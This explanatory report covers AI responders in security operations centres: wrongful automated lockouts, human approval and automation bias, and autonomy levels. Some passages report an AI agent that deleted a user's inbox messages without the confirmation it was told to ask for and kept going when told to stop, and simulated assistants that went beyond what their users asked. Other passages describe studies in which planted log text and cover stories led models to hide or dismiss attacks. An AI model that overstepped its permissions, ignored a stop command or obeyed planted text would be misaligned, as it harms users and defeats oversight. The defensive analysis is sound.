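How much evidence people want before a system acts also depends on who bears the losses. A security provider risks losing a customer if it responds slowly, but the customer usually bears the cost if a wrongful lockout makes it miss a payment run. Government agencies also have to consider people who depend on a hospital or a power company and had no say in how it set up its security tools. A provider that had to compensate customers for wrongful lockouts would probably demand stronger evidence before acting, even if attackers were just as fast.

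## How do automatic responses fail, and how can attackers exploit them?

Automatic responses do the most harm when one wrong signal triggers them on many accounts at once. Services can take hours to recover, even if the action itself is reversed in minutes. Attackers can also provoke a response against an innocent user, or plant text that leads an AI system to overlook an attack. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) found that the most effective planted text misled an older model 20% to 38% of the time, even with their strongest defence.

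### The April 2025 Entra lockouts

On Friday 18 April 2025, Microsoft discovered that it had been logging some users' refresh tokens internally, instead of only details about the tokens as it normally does. The error affected a small percentage of users. Microsoft corrected the logging and invalidated the tokens as a precaution. Invalidating them also generated false alerts that the users' credentials might have leaked, according to a Microsoft statement reproduced in Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025). Microsoft had found no sign that anyone had misused the tokens.

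The alerts raised the users' risk rating in Entra, which then blocked sign-ins in many organisations. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* (2025) quotes an administrator who had about half a dozen blocked users. Their risk ratings had jumped from zero to high, although all used multifactor authentication and none had a suspicious sign-in. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* (2025) reports that the lockouts also affected people who signed in without a password.

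Many administrators blamed a component called MACE Credential Revocation, which had just appeared in their systems without their installing it. The component probably carried out the invalidation Microsoft described, though Microsoft's statement doesn't mention it. The audit log at Office 365 for IT Pros shows that, less than a minute after the component first appeared, it changed the date from which the user's refresh tokens were valid, which fits Microsoft's account. A faulty match had seemed the obvious explanation because Petri describes the component as a tool that looks for users' passwords in stolen data.

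The dates don't match either. Microsoft says it sent the alerts between 04:00 and 09:00 UTC on Sunday 20 April, but the log records the change at 05:01 UTC on Saturday 19 April. The logged time of day falls within Microsoft's window, so the statement may be a day out.

That weekend, Office 365 for IT Pros found no mention of the problem on Microsoft's service health page, and TechRadar reports that support staff gave customers conflicting explanations, including a regional outage that nobody had logged. Administrators could restore access by marking a user as safe or resetting the password. Microsoft later said it had notified all affected customers. None of these sources gives the total number of lockouts.

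This was conventional automation, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that an AI model made any of the decisions. The blocking step relied on the label "leaked credentials" without checking what had produced it. An AI responder that trusted the label would have blocked the same people, though one that looked further might have noticed that some of them had no password that could have leaked.

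### Google Cloud's suspension of Railway

Railway hosts applications and databases for about 3 million users. On 19 May 2026, an automated action by Google Cloud wrongly suspended Railway's production account, along with many other customers' accounts. *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) describes what happened from Railway's side.

Google restored access to the account at 22:29 UTC. The report puts the suspension at 22:20, but Railway's monitoring had already detected failures at 22:10, so the reversal probably took closer to 20 minutes than nine. The outage lasted about eight hours. Railway had to wait for its disks, network and servers to recover separately. Its servers outside Google Cloud kept running, but the system that supplied the routes to them failed. Once the cached routes expired, users couldn't reach these servers either.

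A second automatic defence then slowed the recovery. As Railway's systems came back, they sent GitHub a burst of repeated requests. GitHub limited these requests, which blocked some logins and software builds. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026) adds that customers couldn't reach their database backups during the outage.

TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* (2026) reports that Google was acting against a surge in abuse, particularly cryptocurrency mining, and had warned affected users. Railway says there was no warning. Google had not publicly explained the incident when InfoQ wrote about it, so it isn't clear which signal was wrong or whether an AI model was involved.

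For the cost threshold, an estimate of *C*, the cost of acting on an innocent user, has to cover the time until everything works again. If Railway had counted only the time needed to lift a suspension, it would have underestimated the length of the outage by a factor of at least 20.

### One wrong signal, many accounts

A vendor's accuracy figure for an AI responder doesn't show whether its mistakes happen separately or all at once. Suppose a company has 5,000 accounts and the responder wrongly disables each of them on one day in 1,000. If the mistakes are unrelated, about five people lose access each day, and hardly ever more than 15. If one shared fault causes all the mistakes, nobody loses access on 999 days out of 1,000, and all 5,000 people lose it on the other day, including the help desk. The error rate is the same in both cases.

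Shared faults often arrive in updates. *EX1227432* (2026), a Microsoft service alert, reports that an updated rule for spotting suspicious web addresses caused email to be wrongly quarantined from 5 to 12 February. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Own Anti-Phishing System Has Been Blocking Legitimate Business Emails* reports that a machine-learning model wrongly flagged Gmail messages as spam in May 2025. Both rules and models can evidently cause such failures, though a faulty rule is easier to read and correct.

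A wrong signal can also cause an automatic response to damage something that other security checks depend on. Windows uses root certificates to judge whether websites and programs are genuine. *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates* (Underhill, 2026) reports that an update on 30 April led Defender to flag some of these certificates as malware and, in some cases, remove them. *Microsoft Defender Incorrectly Flagged DigiCert Root Certificates as Malware* (Hanspal, 2026) said that a corrected update should restore them automatically.

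### One tool confirming another

In the Entra case, invalidating a token led to an alert, the alert to a high risk rating, and the rating to a block. An AI responder investigating afterwards could find all three in its records and count them as separate pieces of evidence, although they all resulted from the invalidation.

Counting the same evidence twice can change the decision. Suppose a thief controls one account in 1,000, and a signal is 100 times as common on stolen accounts as on others. One signal raises the probability of theft from 0.1% to about 9%. A second, independent signal of the same strength raises it to about 91%, just above the 89% threshold for shutting down the payments service account. If the second signal only repeats the first, the probability is still about 9%, and the shutdown is probably a mistake.

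The remedy is to record where each signal came from and count signals with the same origin once. Tracing the origin takes a few extra searches. The delay is worthwhile before an expensive shutdown, but less so before disabling an ordinary employee's account, since 9% is already above that account's 4% threshold.

### Responders without their tools

A response can disable the tools needed to undo it, as happened at Cloudflare in February 2025. An employee handling a report of a phishing site hosted on R2, the company's storage service, disabled the gateway to all of R2 instead of just that site (Cloudflare, 2025). The software allowed the employee's mistake because nobody had set it up to recognise and protect Cloudflare's own accounts.

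Staff found the cause after about half an hour and tried to switch R2 back on, but their administration tool didn't work because it relied on R2. They had to find colleagues with deeper access, and recovery began 24 minutes after the failed attempt. The main outage lasted 59 minutes.

Responders can also lose sight of automatic actions that are still running. On 29 May 2025, a faulty automated process at SentinelOne, which was not a security response, deleted network routes that the company's services needed. According to SentinelOne (2025), customers' security teams couldn't use their management console until about six and a half hours after the deletion, partly because engineers had to restore some routes by hand. Axios' *SentinelOne says services restored after hours-long outage* (2025) reports that the software on customers' computers kept blocking malicious activity, but the teams couldn't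 see what it was blocking.

SentinelOne designs its software to keep working without a connection, which makes sense for stopping malware. There is a much weaker case for letting an AI responder keep disabling accounts while offline, because nobody can spot or reverse its mistakes. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written by the Australian Signals Directorate with agencies from the other Five Eyes countries, recommends that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to people. A company could treat any lockout decision as uncertain when its console is unavailable, and leave malware blocking switched on.

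### Too many escalations

Too many alerts can hide an attack that the system has correctly detected. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated the logs of a large cloud provider and planted 26 types of attack in them. Simple signature rules caught 73% of the attacks but also raised 4,640 false positives a day. If analysts started with the highest-ranked alerts and could handle only 100 false positives a day, they would find 1% of the attacks. Even with better detection methods, making the simulated company ten times larger halved the share of attacks found within a limit of ten false positives a day.

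Mass false alarms are also dangerous because people start clearing alerts in bulk. In the Entra case, Petri advised administrators to check when each user's risk rating had changed and to mark as safe only the accounts affected by Microsoft's error. This was sensible, but a real leak reported in the same few hours could have looked identical to the false alarms. An attacker might also deliberately trigger a flood of false alarms to hide a quieter intrusion.

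Grouping alerts by cause and account helps. Canale also tested a fast path that sends rare, severe signals straight to analysts. Those signals are not delayed, but everything else waits longer while analysts deal with them. The fast path has to stay limited to such signals, or it will be flooded too.

### How attackers can provoke a lockout

Some attackers want to lock people out of their accounts. Elastic's *Microsoft Entra ID Exccessive Account Lockouts Detected*, a guide to a detection rule, explains that repeated failed sign-ins typically cause lockouts and often come from password guessing. An outsider can therefore deny someone access without learning the password. An AI responder could give attackers more ways to do this, because it may also respond to an unfamiliar device or an odd message.

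The cost threshold makes such abuse easier if a company applies it without considering attackers. A responder that disables an employee's account at a 4% chance of attack needs only weak evidence, which an attacker may be able to supply. The attacker can also choose the worst moment, such as just before the finance employee releases the payments at 07:00. The company should therefore estimate *C* for a bad moment instead of an average one for any response that outsiders can trigger.

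### Text planted in the evidence

Prompt injection is harder to avoid in a SOC than in most places, because logs contain web addresses, user names and other text that intruders chose. Pandey and Bhujang tested four kinds of planted text on GPT-4o-mini, using 120 malicious log entries for each combination of text type, task and defence. They counted an injection as successful if the model called the logged attack harmless, left it out of a summary or advised against acting on it. Their strongest defence overall marked the log fields as untrusted and restricted the model to a few fixed answers.

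| Task | Average success, no defence | Average success, strongest defence | Most effective text, no defence | Most effective text, strongest defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether an entry is malicious | 21% | 12% | 68% | 33% |
| Summarising the incident | 38% | 16% | 96% | 38% |
| Recommending a response | 21% | 8% | 39% | 20% |

Across all three tasks, the defence cut the attacks' average success rate from 26.6% to 11.8%. Those averages understate the risk because two of the four kinds of text hardly ever worked, and a competent attacker would avoid them. When the model only had to judge an entry, simply marking the fields as untrusted worked better than the defence, holding the most effective text to a 17% success rate.

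When the planted text corrupted a summary, the summary usually left the attack out or played it down, and seldom called it harmless outright. A check for the word "benign" would therefore miss most of these failures, and an analyst who reads only the summary might miss them too.

These rates may be too high for current models. Canale's more recent tests, which included Gemini 4, are only partly reassuring. A language model removed 90% of the false positives it was given, but it also dismissed 31% to 44% of the attacks. It dismissed more attacks when the attackers had added cover stories, or innocent explanations for their actions. Filters that look for suspicious instructions won't reliably catch cover stories, which need not contain any. The AI has to check the explanation against records that the attacker cannot write to.

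Canale got better results by limiting what the model could decide. A fixed policy sent the riskiest alerts to analysts without input from the model, and the model could close other alerts only when its confidence was high. In three simulations, 80% of the detected attacks reached analysts regardless of the model's output. An attacker who adapted his cover stories failed to hide any of the seven attacks he tried. Seven attempts are too few to be sure that this approach fails, since a method that works a third of the time would fail seven times in a row about one time in 17.

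The same system wrongly dismissed four attacks in three further simulations, and it detected only 17% of attacks of types that Canale had not used for tuning. The simulated company also had ideal logs, so a real SOC may get worse results. The policy is still a good idea, because planted text cannot affect the alerts it sends directly to analysts.

Both studies tested text meant to hide an attack, but neither measured how often planted text can make an AI responder lock out an innocent user. That rate would matter more for a system that acts without approval.

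### Borrowing an agent's authority

An AI responder that can disable any account has more power than most of the people whose messages it reads. Any of them who can influence its actions gains some of that power. Security specialists call this the "confused deputy" problem. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's hypothetical examples, an agent that installs updates also has permission to change almost any file. An insider who isn't in the privileged IT group gets the agent to delete firewall logs during a routine update. In another example, the records of an attacker's actions look legitimate because they carry a trusted agent's identity.

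The guidance gives no measured rate for this kind of abuse, but its main remedy, giving agents fewer permissions, limits what an attacker can do through them however often it happens. It also recommends keeping agents from changing their own privileges and requiring a person to review any request to delete logs.

### Technical limits and their cost in speed

The limits below work best outside the AI model, in ordinary software that planted text cannot persuade.

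| Failure | Remedy | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong signal disables many accounts | A cap on lockouts per hour | None below the cap; above it, the wait for a person |
| A lockout stops a critical service or shuts out administrators | Protected accounts that only people may disable | An intruder in one keeps access until someone responds |
| A block outlasts the reason for it | An expiry time | None at first; someone has to review the block before it ends |
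| Planted text or borrowed authority leads to a harmful action | Separate components for reading and acting | Very little for a fixed check, seconds for a second model, minutes for a person |
| Responders lose the tools they need | A tested way to restore access | None during an attack, but staff have to practise |

With a cap of 20 lockouts an hour, the shared fault in the company with 5,000 accounts would disable 20 of them before the system had to pause. The cap would also slow the response to a real attack. If an attacker had taken over 200 accounts, the system would take nine hours to reach the last one, unless the analyst on call lifted the cap. An attacker could also trigger false alarms to use up the hourly lockouts, so the system should page someone as soon as it reaches the cap.

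A cap on lockouts at each company would have done little in the Entra case. Office 365 for IT Pros had one blocked account and the administrator quoted by TechRadar had about six, which few companies would consider a large number. Only Microsoft could see the total. Suppliers whose alerts trigger lockouts at many companies therefore need caps of their own.

A list of protected accounts works only if it is complete. Cloudflare had relied on its teams to label internal accounts correctly, and is changing how it creates accounts so that protection no longer depends on those labels. It is also starting to require a second person to approve unusual shutdowns. Waiting for approval is most dangerous for the accounts an intruder would most like to control. If the person on call takes 20 minutes to respond, an intruder in the payments service account keeps access for those 20 minutes, though the responder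 could hold new payments in the meantime.

Expiry times limit the harm from automatic blocks that outlast the incident they were meant for. GitHub's *When protections outlive their purpose* describes how emergency rules from past incidents went on blocking ordinary visitors. The rules wrongly stopped only three or four requests in 100,000, and GitHub found the problem after users complained on social media. It now plans to treat such measures as temporary unless someone makes a documented decision to keep them. Expiry is riskier when the block is on a stolen account, because the thief could return when it ends. In that case, the deadline should prompt a review, and the account should reopen only after a password reset and a new sign-in.

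A company can separate reading from acting by using two components. The first is a model that reads emails and logs but can't change anything. It fills in a fixed form with the account, the proposed action and the evidence. The second component, which has the necessary permissions but never sees the original text, checks the form against the caps and the list of protected accounts before it acts. The Australian Signals Directorate calls these roles "Reader" and "Actuator". If the second component is also a language model, it might add about one to six seconds, judging by the time Canale measured for triaging an alert. Planted text can still produce a wrong verdict, but the separation limits the damage.

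A way to restore access needs testing under the conditions in which people would use it. Cloudflare's tool would presumably have passed any test done while R2 was running. An agent may also be able to take an action it cannot undo. Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes an AI assistant, not a security tool, that removed a gym customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change.

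If a supplier imposed the lockout, the company also needs to know whom to call. The operator of the certificate service SSLMate describes on agwa.name appealing a partial Google Cloud suspension on a Friday and receiving an automated notice of a full suspension that Sunday. Google restored access on Monday, after the complaint had reached the front page of Hacker News. Rehearsing recovery with the supplier would show how long it is likely to take, and therefore what figure to use for *C*.

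## Who should receive an escalated alert, and does human approval catch errors?

An escalated alert should go to whoever has the authority to make the next decision, usually an analyst or incident lead and only sometimes an executive. Human approval catches some of an AI system's errors, but people get worse at spotting an attack once the AI has called it harmless. In a Microsoft trial, security analysts who saw such a verdict missed 46% of the planted attacks, while analysts working without the AI missed 17%.

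### The escalation path

The tier-1 analyst passes on the finance alert because other people know things that she doesn't, or may do things that she may not. Companies differ in the details, but the decisions usually divide like this:

| Person | Needs to know | May decide |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | What the AI searched for, what it found and which searches came back empty | Whether to dismiss or escalate; whether to disable an ordinary account, if policy allows |
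| Incident lead | Which accounts and systems the intruder may have reached, and what responders have already done | Whether to declare an incident, what to contain first and whom to call in |
| System owner | What the response would interrupt, and for how long | Which work has to continue, and by what workaround |
| Executives | The likely loss from acting and from waiting, and how strong the evidence is | Whether to shut down or rebuild a critical service; whether to contact the authorities |
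| Lawyers | What the company knows, and when it learned it | Which reporting duties to advise on, and what wording is safe |
| Regulators, customers, police | Confirmed facts that affect them | Whether to investigate, or how to protect themselves |

NIST doesn't require executives to approve drastic steps. In SP 800-61 Revision 3, Nelson and colleagues write only that leadership "may have" authority over them, in a list of example roles that they expect to differ between organisations. They recommend more firmly that people have the authority their incident duties require, and that company policy document those duties. A company can therefore let the on-call incident lead shut down the payments service at 02:00 and still follow the guideline. The guideline also says responders should keep system owners informed and draw on the owners' knowledge of priorities, but it doesn't give owners a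 veto.

An analyst can call everyone she needs at once instead of going through each rank in turn. If the alert concerns the payments service account, she already knows that she will need the incident lead, the system owner and an executive. If each takes 15 minutes to answer, calling them together takes 15 minutes instead of 45. The call also has to reach someone on duty, and the process at Hugging Face seems to have failed at this step.

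### Approval, supervision and audit

If each action needs approval, the AI responder proposes disabling the finance account and waits for an analyst. A wrong lockout then happens only if both the AI and the analyst make a mistake. But the thief keeps reading mail during the wait, and the company has to decide in advance what happens if nobody answers.

Under supervision, the AI disables the account at once and notifies an analyst, who can stop or reverse the action. A lockout often takes effect in under a minute, so the analyst can usually only reverse it. That is acceptable for a lockout but poor protection against deleting files. The stop command also has to work. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and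 did not stop when she told it to.

With audit afterwards, the AI acts alone and people later check a sample of its decisions. This takes the least time and can reveal patterns, such as a tool that keeps locking out employees who travel. It comes too late to help someone who has already been locked out, and small samples usually miss rare errors such as false dismissals.

A SOC can use all three, for example approval for service accounts, supervision for employees' accounts and audit for dismissed alerts. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) proposes a finer scale of five levels of autonomy, from manual to fully autonomous, with the right level depending on the task's complexity and risk and on how far people can trust the AI with it.

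Software developers already mix these arrangements when they use AI agents. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115. They found that people set limits in advance, watch the agent work or review the result, and that they adjust their scrutiny to the risk, their trust in the agent and the time available. Adjusting scrutiny to the time available is a problem in incident response, because analysts are under the most time pressure during an attack, when a wrong approval could do the most harm.

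### How much time review takes

At AIDA's test rates, and if one alert in 1,000 is an attack, analysts receive about 127 escalations for every 10,000 alerts. Reviewing them takes about 21 hours at ten minutes each, or about two hours at one minute each.

Whether 21 hours is a lot depends on how quickly the alerts arrive. A SOC that gets 100 alerts a day takes 100 days to receive 10,000, so careful review takes about 13 minutes a day and there is no reason to rush it. At the 3,000 alerts a day that Fuchs reports for enterprises, careful review takes more than six hours a day, which is most of one analyst's shift.

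The AI's false-alarm rate matters even more. If the AI had the same rates as Amazon's agent, the same 10,000 alerts would produce about 2,670 escalations and 445 hours of careful review. A SOC with 3,000 alerts a day would need about 17 analysts working full-time on these reviews. Few SOCs could afford that, so they would probably cut the time per alert. In a one-minute review, an analyst could read the AI's summary but not check it against the logs.

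### Experiments on catching the AI's errors

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports the experiment closest to SOC work. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent he tested. He recruited 167 outside security analysts, who each judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group of 52 worked without AI. A second group of 56 saw the agent's verdict and reasons, and a note that its "not malicious" verdicts were about 95% correct. A third group received the emails in the agent's order but didn't know an AI was involved.

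The agent had judged all the emails correctly, so Bono planted errors. Each analyst's queue included one malicious email labelled harmless, with a plausible explanation, and one harmless email labelled malicious. These were the results for the first two groups:

| Email | Analysts without AI | Analysts who saw the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, but labelled harmless | 17% missed it | 46% missed it |
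| Harmless, but labelled malicious | 48% wrongly agreed | 54% wrongly agreed |
| Harmless, and labelled harmless | 65% cleared it | 86% cleared it |

The analysts without AI saw no labels, so "agreed" in their column means only that they reached the same wrong verdict by themselves.

The last row shows why people follow the AI. Its verdicts helped analysts clear far more of the harmless emails, but trusting those verdicts also made them miss attacks.

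Bono concludes that analysts don't rubber-stamp malicious verdicts, because the difference in the second row is not statistically significant. The evidence for this is weak, because each person saw only one such email and the result is consistent with a true increase of 20 percentage points. More importantly for automatic lockouts, about half the analysts judged a harmless email malicious whether or not they saw the AI's verdict. If approving a lockout is about as hard as judging that email, an approval step would stop only about half of the wrong lockouts.

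He also recommends that analysts shouldn't read the emails the agent has dismissed, since they mostly agree with it anyway. But they still caught 54% of the planted attacks. Suppose the agent misses 20% of malicious emails, as Bono assumed from Microsoft's internal measurements, and 12% of reported emails are malicious, as in his sample. Analysts reading every dismissed email would then catch one more attack for roughly every two hours of work, and wrongly flag about nine harmless emails along the way. Some companies would consider that worthwhile. (The two hours assume just under two minutes per email. Bono's table gives the times in seconds, but they match the total only if they are minutes.)

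People did much worse in a larger test involving coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most requests are probably safe, so that rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had an outside research company test 1,053 paid professionals, replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

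Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. People refused only six of the 116 it let through, so requiring human approval after the check would have added very little. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it was promoting the automatic check as a replacement for approval. The testers may also have been less careful than usual because a bad command in the test environment could not damage anything of their own. Even so, a SOC that asks for many approvals per shift should expect the later ones to get less attention. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

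Yan's experiment used everyday tasks and people from outside the software industry. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what its user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action allowed 96 of the 238 actions that went beyond the request (40%). Thirty of those approvals were for phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which was hardly a mistake. Excluding that action, participants still allowed 32%, including reading private messages and permanently deleting a work file.

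### Evidence from experts and working SOCs

Experts doing their own jobs seem less prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system even when other evidence contradicts it. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. Several of the nine studies used paid online workers who had no stake in the tasks. All four studies that did not find the bias tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Three of the nine also did this, and the bias they found was much weaker.

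In two recent studies, people sometimes followed wrong advice from an AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) estimates that cadets at the US Military Academy did so 8.3% of the time on easy identification tasks, compared with 18.2% for the general public. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate. They gave up a correct judgement for a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The 560 include cases in which the AI was right, so the rate when it was wrong must be higher. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent.

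Microsoft's trial is a reason not to rely too much on expertise, because its participants were professionals doing a familiar task. But they didn't know the company whose email they were judging, so an analyst who knows her own colleagues might do better.

Studies of working SOCs cover analysts' habits more than error rates. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 over the ten months from May 2023 to March 2024. The analysts most often used it to understand or write computer commands (31%), followed by writing and editing text (22%). Singh and colleagues report that the analysts made the decisions themselves.

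The study's set-up partly explains that result. GPT-4 had no access to eSentire's systems, and analysts were not allowed to give it confidential data, so it could hardly have investigated an alert by itself. The participants were volunteers, and one of them sent almost a fifth of the queries. Singh and colleagues didn't measure whether analysts noticed wrong answers, so the study isn't evidence that human review works.

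More recent interviews are less reassuring. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) spoke to 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. In almost all the interviews, practitioners rated over-reliance highest of the five risks presented to them, mainly because it could lead to missed attacks. A few admitted that they didn't always check the AI's output. They blamed time pressure, fatigue and convincing explanations, and said that analysts feel less responsible for a decision they share with an AI.

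### Whether approval becomes a formality

One SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues how human review might disappear without anyone deciding to drop it. Analysts come to trust a tool that works, and one day they "skip the review, because it's easier". If they do this often enough, the AI is making the decisions. The company may then be worse off than if it had openly automated them, because it still believes a person is checking and so may have weaker technical limits.

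Reviewers can also get into the habit of rejecting every escalation. If eleven out of twelve escalations are false, an analyst who dismisses them all is right more than 90% of the time but catches no attacks. A SOC should therefore watch for reviewers who reject everything as well as those who approve everything.

Asking for fewer approvals probably helps over a whole shift, but it doesn't make people read each request properly. The refusal rate fell during Anthropic's long sessions, which supports asking less often, but even the early rate was only 17%. In Yan's experiment, participants who could set standing rules received about 11 requests instead of 18, yet they approved 67% of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about. They had mostly set the rules to "ask", which left the decisions for later.

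It may be better to have people approve a rule than approve each use of it. A SOC analyst told Thurner and colleagues that his team releases a playbook only after at least two people have approved it. Reviewers can do this when no incident is under way, so they have time to discuss its effects, such as what would happen to the finance department at 07:00. In Yan's short online study, by contrast, participants set standing rules alone. A playbook can't anticipate every case, so someone still has to review the unusual ones.

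Reviewers also need to see what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving AI agents and files. In 31 of them, the approval request had shown a technical command but not its effect. A request to "disable account 4417" has the same fault. It should state that the employee will lose access to her mail until someone restores the account, and that she has to release payments at 07:00.

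Singh and colleagues advise showing evidence rather than recommendations. A SOC could have the analyst record her own view of the sign-in and the forwarding rule before she sees the AI's verdict, much as the medical experts did. This should preserve more of her independent judgement. But it takes longer, and in Microsoft's trial, analysts without AI wrongly flagged more harmless emails. The step is probably best reserved for decisions about service accounts and other high-stakes cases.

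A SOC can test whether its reviewers are paying attention by planting wrong verdicts among the real ones. If it plants 20 attacks labelled harmless, a reviewer who performs like the analysts without AI in Microsoft's trial would catch about 17, and one who performs like the analysts with AI would catch about 11. The software must ensure that approving a planted request does nothing, as it did in Anthropic's test. Planted cases should include wrong lockouts as well as wrong dismissals.

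Reviewers also need enough time to refuse, and refusing has to be as easy as approving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked an AI's suggestions. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. If an analyst can approve a lockout with one click but has to write a paragraph to refuse it, the company should expect analysts to approve too many lockouts.

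Naming one responsible reviewer per decision should help against the loss of responsibility that practitioners described. A second reviewer adds less when both read the same persuasive explanation, because their errors are then not independent. If their errors were independent and each missed 46% of wrong dismissals, both would miss only 21%. The reviewer does not have to be senior. In Microsoft's trial, analysts with less than a year's experience caught 8 to 9 percentage points more of the malicious emails than the others, which Bono attributes to their daily practice with such emails.

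### When the law requires a report

Reporting an incident outside the company has legal deadlines, and some start before the investigation is finished. The table compares the first deadlines under five sets of rules. The laws place the duty on the company, so the last column is only a suggestion of who could sensibly make the judgement, not a legal requirement.

| Rule | Who has to report | First deadline | What starts the clock | Who could judge it |
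|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 (US) | Public companies | 4 business days | Deciding that the incident is material, meaning important to investors | Executives, with lawyers |
| NIS2 (EU) | Organisations in sectors such as energy, health and digital services | 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice | Becoming aware of a significant incident | Incident lead, with lawyers |
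| DORA (EU) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | 4 hours, and normally no later than 24 hours after becoming aware | Classifying the incident as major | Incident lead, with compliance staff |
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of the most advanced AI models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovering a critical safety incident | Safety and legal leaders |
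| RAISE Act (New York), from January 2027 | Large developers of such models | 72 hours | Knowing of a critical safety incident | Safety and legal leaders |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to companies that develop advanced AI, not to a company that uses an AI tool in its SOC. They also cover a different kind of event. SB 53 mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so the theft of a finance employee's mail would not qualify.

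For the finance company, the main difference is that some reporting deadlines start when it learns something and others when it makes a decision. If it falls under NIS2 and learns at 02:30 on Friday that the incident is significant, it must send an early warning by 02:30 on Saturday. If it is also listed in the US and its executives decide that Friday that the incident is material, the SEC filing is due the following Thursday. Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident* explains that companies must assess materiality promptly, so executives can't simply put off the decision.

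The SEC deadline may change. In April 2026, five financial trade associations asked the SEC to withdraw or narrow the rule, according to freewritings.law. The SEC is also reviewing its disclosure rules more broadly, and A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) forecasts some final rules in early 2027.

AI triage makes the moment of awareness harder to identify. NIS2 doesn't define it, so a company and its regulator could disagree about whether it begins when the AI reaches a verdict or when an employee reads it. If it begins with the verdict, the 24 hours could run out over a weekend before anyone opens the alert. The safest course is to record both times and have the AI page someone immediately whenever an incident might be reportable.

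### What an AI tool may draft, and what it should not send

An AI tool can calculate deadlines and draft most of the paperwork, including a timeline, a list of affected accounts, a regulator's form and a letter to customers. Someone then has to check the facts. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a study of an AI assistant in a working SOC, cites an earlier test with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries written entirely by AI often left out critical details or introduced errors. Writing them with AI help could save analysts effort, and the results were easier to read. Each statement in a draft should link to the log record behind it, so that the reviewer doesn't have to repeat the whole investigation.

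The tool should not send a report to a regulator, a customer or the police by itself, or decide that an incident is material or major. Nelson and colleagues recommend that designated people contact regulators and police, based on criteria in the response plan and with management approval. A company can correct a wrong notice, but customers may already have acted on it. Even a correct message can do harm if it goes to the wrong place. In the finance case, an automatic warning to the employee's mailbox would also show the thief that the SOC had found him.

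Sending these reports automatically also has little benefit. A few minutes can matter when an intruder is copying mail, but the shortest reporting deadline in the table is four hours. That is enough time for a person to read a short notice, if the company has someone on call who is allowed to send it.

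## How is an AI tool's authority to act recorded and enforced?

A company can use a short table to record what an AI tool may do, with an autonomy level for each kind of action. Enforcing the table requires permissions and checks outside the AI model, because planted text can lead a model to ignore a written instruction. Both steps are sensible, but no published trial shows how much harm they prevent.

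Many organisations have no record of what their AI tools are authorised to do. In Bromiley's survey, 41% of organisations used generative AI for security work under a strict policy, while 39% used it informally without any policy.

### Five levels, from manual work to later audit

Mohsin and colleagues adapted their five autonomy levels from the scale for self-driving cars. Lenny Zeltser, a security specialist, uses almost the same levels in his Security Autonomy Matrix (2026), which he summarises in an article for SANS.

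| Level | Mohsin and colleagues | Zeltser | What happens to the finance account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual | Manual | An analyst reads the logs and disables the account |
| 1 | AI-assisted | Advisory | The AI recommends disabling it, and an analyst does so |
| 2 | Semi-autonomous | Supervised | The AI disables it after an analyst approves |
| 3 | Conditionally autonomous | Conditional | The AI disables it within set limits and refers exceptions to an analyst |
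| 4 | Fully autonomous | Independent | The AI disables it, and people audit its decisions later |

Zeltser's "Supervised" means that a person approves every action, not just watches and can intervene. He considers the step to "Conditional" the largest increase in authority because the AI can then act without approval.

Mohsin and colleagues also propose a formula for choosing the level. They score a task's complexity *C*, its risk *R* and people's trust in the AI *T* from 0 to 1. Trust is a weighted average of how well the AI explains itself, how well it has performed and how certain it is. Autonomy is then

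*A* = 1 − (λ₁*C* + λ₂*R*)(1 − *T*),

where λ₁ and λ₂ set how much complexity and risk count. Suppose both weights are 0.5, trust is 0.6, and the finance lockout scores 0.4 for complexity and 0.6 for risk. Autonomy comes to 0.8, which is level 3.

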